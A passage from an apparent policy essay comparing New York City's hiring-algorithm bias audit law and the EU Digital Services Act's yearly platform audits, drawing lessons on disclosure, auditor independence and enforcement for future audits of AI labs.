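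The required calculation is simple. If a tool selects 20% of women and 40% of men, the auditor divides the first rate by the second and reports an impact ratio of 0.5 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although the employer might then face a discrimination claim under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used the kind of hiring tool it covers. An employer could also decide for itself that the law didn't apply because a person still made the real decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an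 exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

Employers also had a reason not to publish, because posting a bad ratio gave rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit, and the city was unlikely to contact employers that posted nothing. In a related study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the audits and found that the law hadn't clearly defined which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent.

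The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible for the law had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

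An employer could be fined up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counted as a separate violation, so the fines for a full year could exceed $500,000, probably far more than the cost of calculating a few ratios. The low chance of detection seems to have weakened the threat more than the size of the fines did. In Illinois, by contrast, the fine itself will be small compared with the cost of a thorough audit.

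Frontier labs would find it harder to hide this way because there are so few of them that a missing report would be obvious. Vague definitions could still cause similar trouble inside an audit. If a lab withheld its grader code as not "reasonably necessary", readers of the audit report wouldn't know whether the missing material was irrelevant or damaging. The New York case is also discouraging because its auditors had a clear number to calculate, which alignment auditors don't have.

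### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies compulsory audits to a smaller and more visible group of companies. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors must have access to all relevant data and premises, and their fees can't depend on the result. A firm can't do the audit if it sold the platform other services related to the audit during the previous year. The maximum fine for breaking the Act is 6% of worldwide turnover.

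The platforms still choose their auditors. Before the Act became law, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that a handful of very large clients could gain too much influence over the firms that audited them. Large accounting firms, including EY for Meta and KPMG for TikTok, did much of the work for the first reports, which appeared in late 2024.

Compliance with the duty to publish was far better than in New York. Several large platforms received negative opinions, which shows that their auditors were willing to criticise clients who paid them. But a platform receives a negative overall opinion if it fails a single duty, however minor. Readers therefore have to compare the findings on individual duties, which can run to hundreds of pages.

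The reports also cannot show what the auditors missed. In Gujarat, the false readings became obvious only when a second team measured the same chimneys. A regulator could check platform audits the same way, by having another team repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests.

AI legislation could easily copy one procedure from the Act. If an audit isn't fully positive, the platform must adopt a report within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations. In it, the platform must explain how it will carry them out, or justify rejecting them and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the report within three months of receiving the audit. Illinois's law has no comparable step. A lab that had to explain in writing why it wouldn't repair a grader would at least leave a record for the next auditor, and for a court if the fault later caused harm.

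Some of the platforms' duties are also easier to audit than others. An auditor can check whether a platform keeps a public archive of its advertisements by searching it for a sample of ads. It is much harder to judge whether a platform has done enough to reduce "systemic risks" to elections or public health, because the Act sets no numerical limit and auditors can't observe what would have happened without the platform's precautions. Similarly, AI auditors can check a lab's records more easily than they can judge its models.
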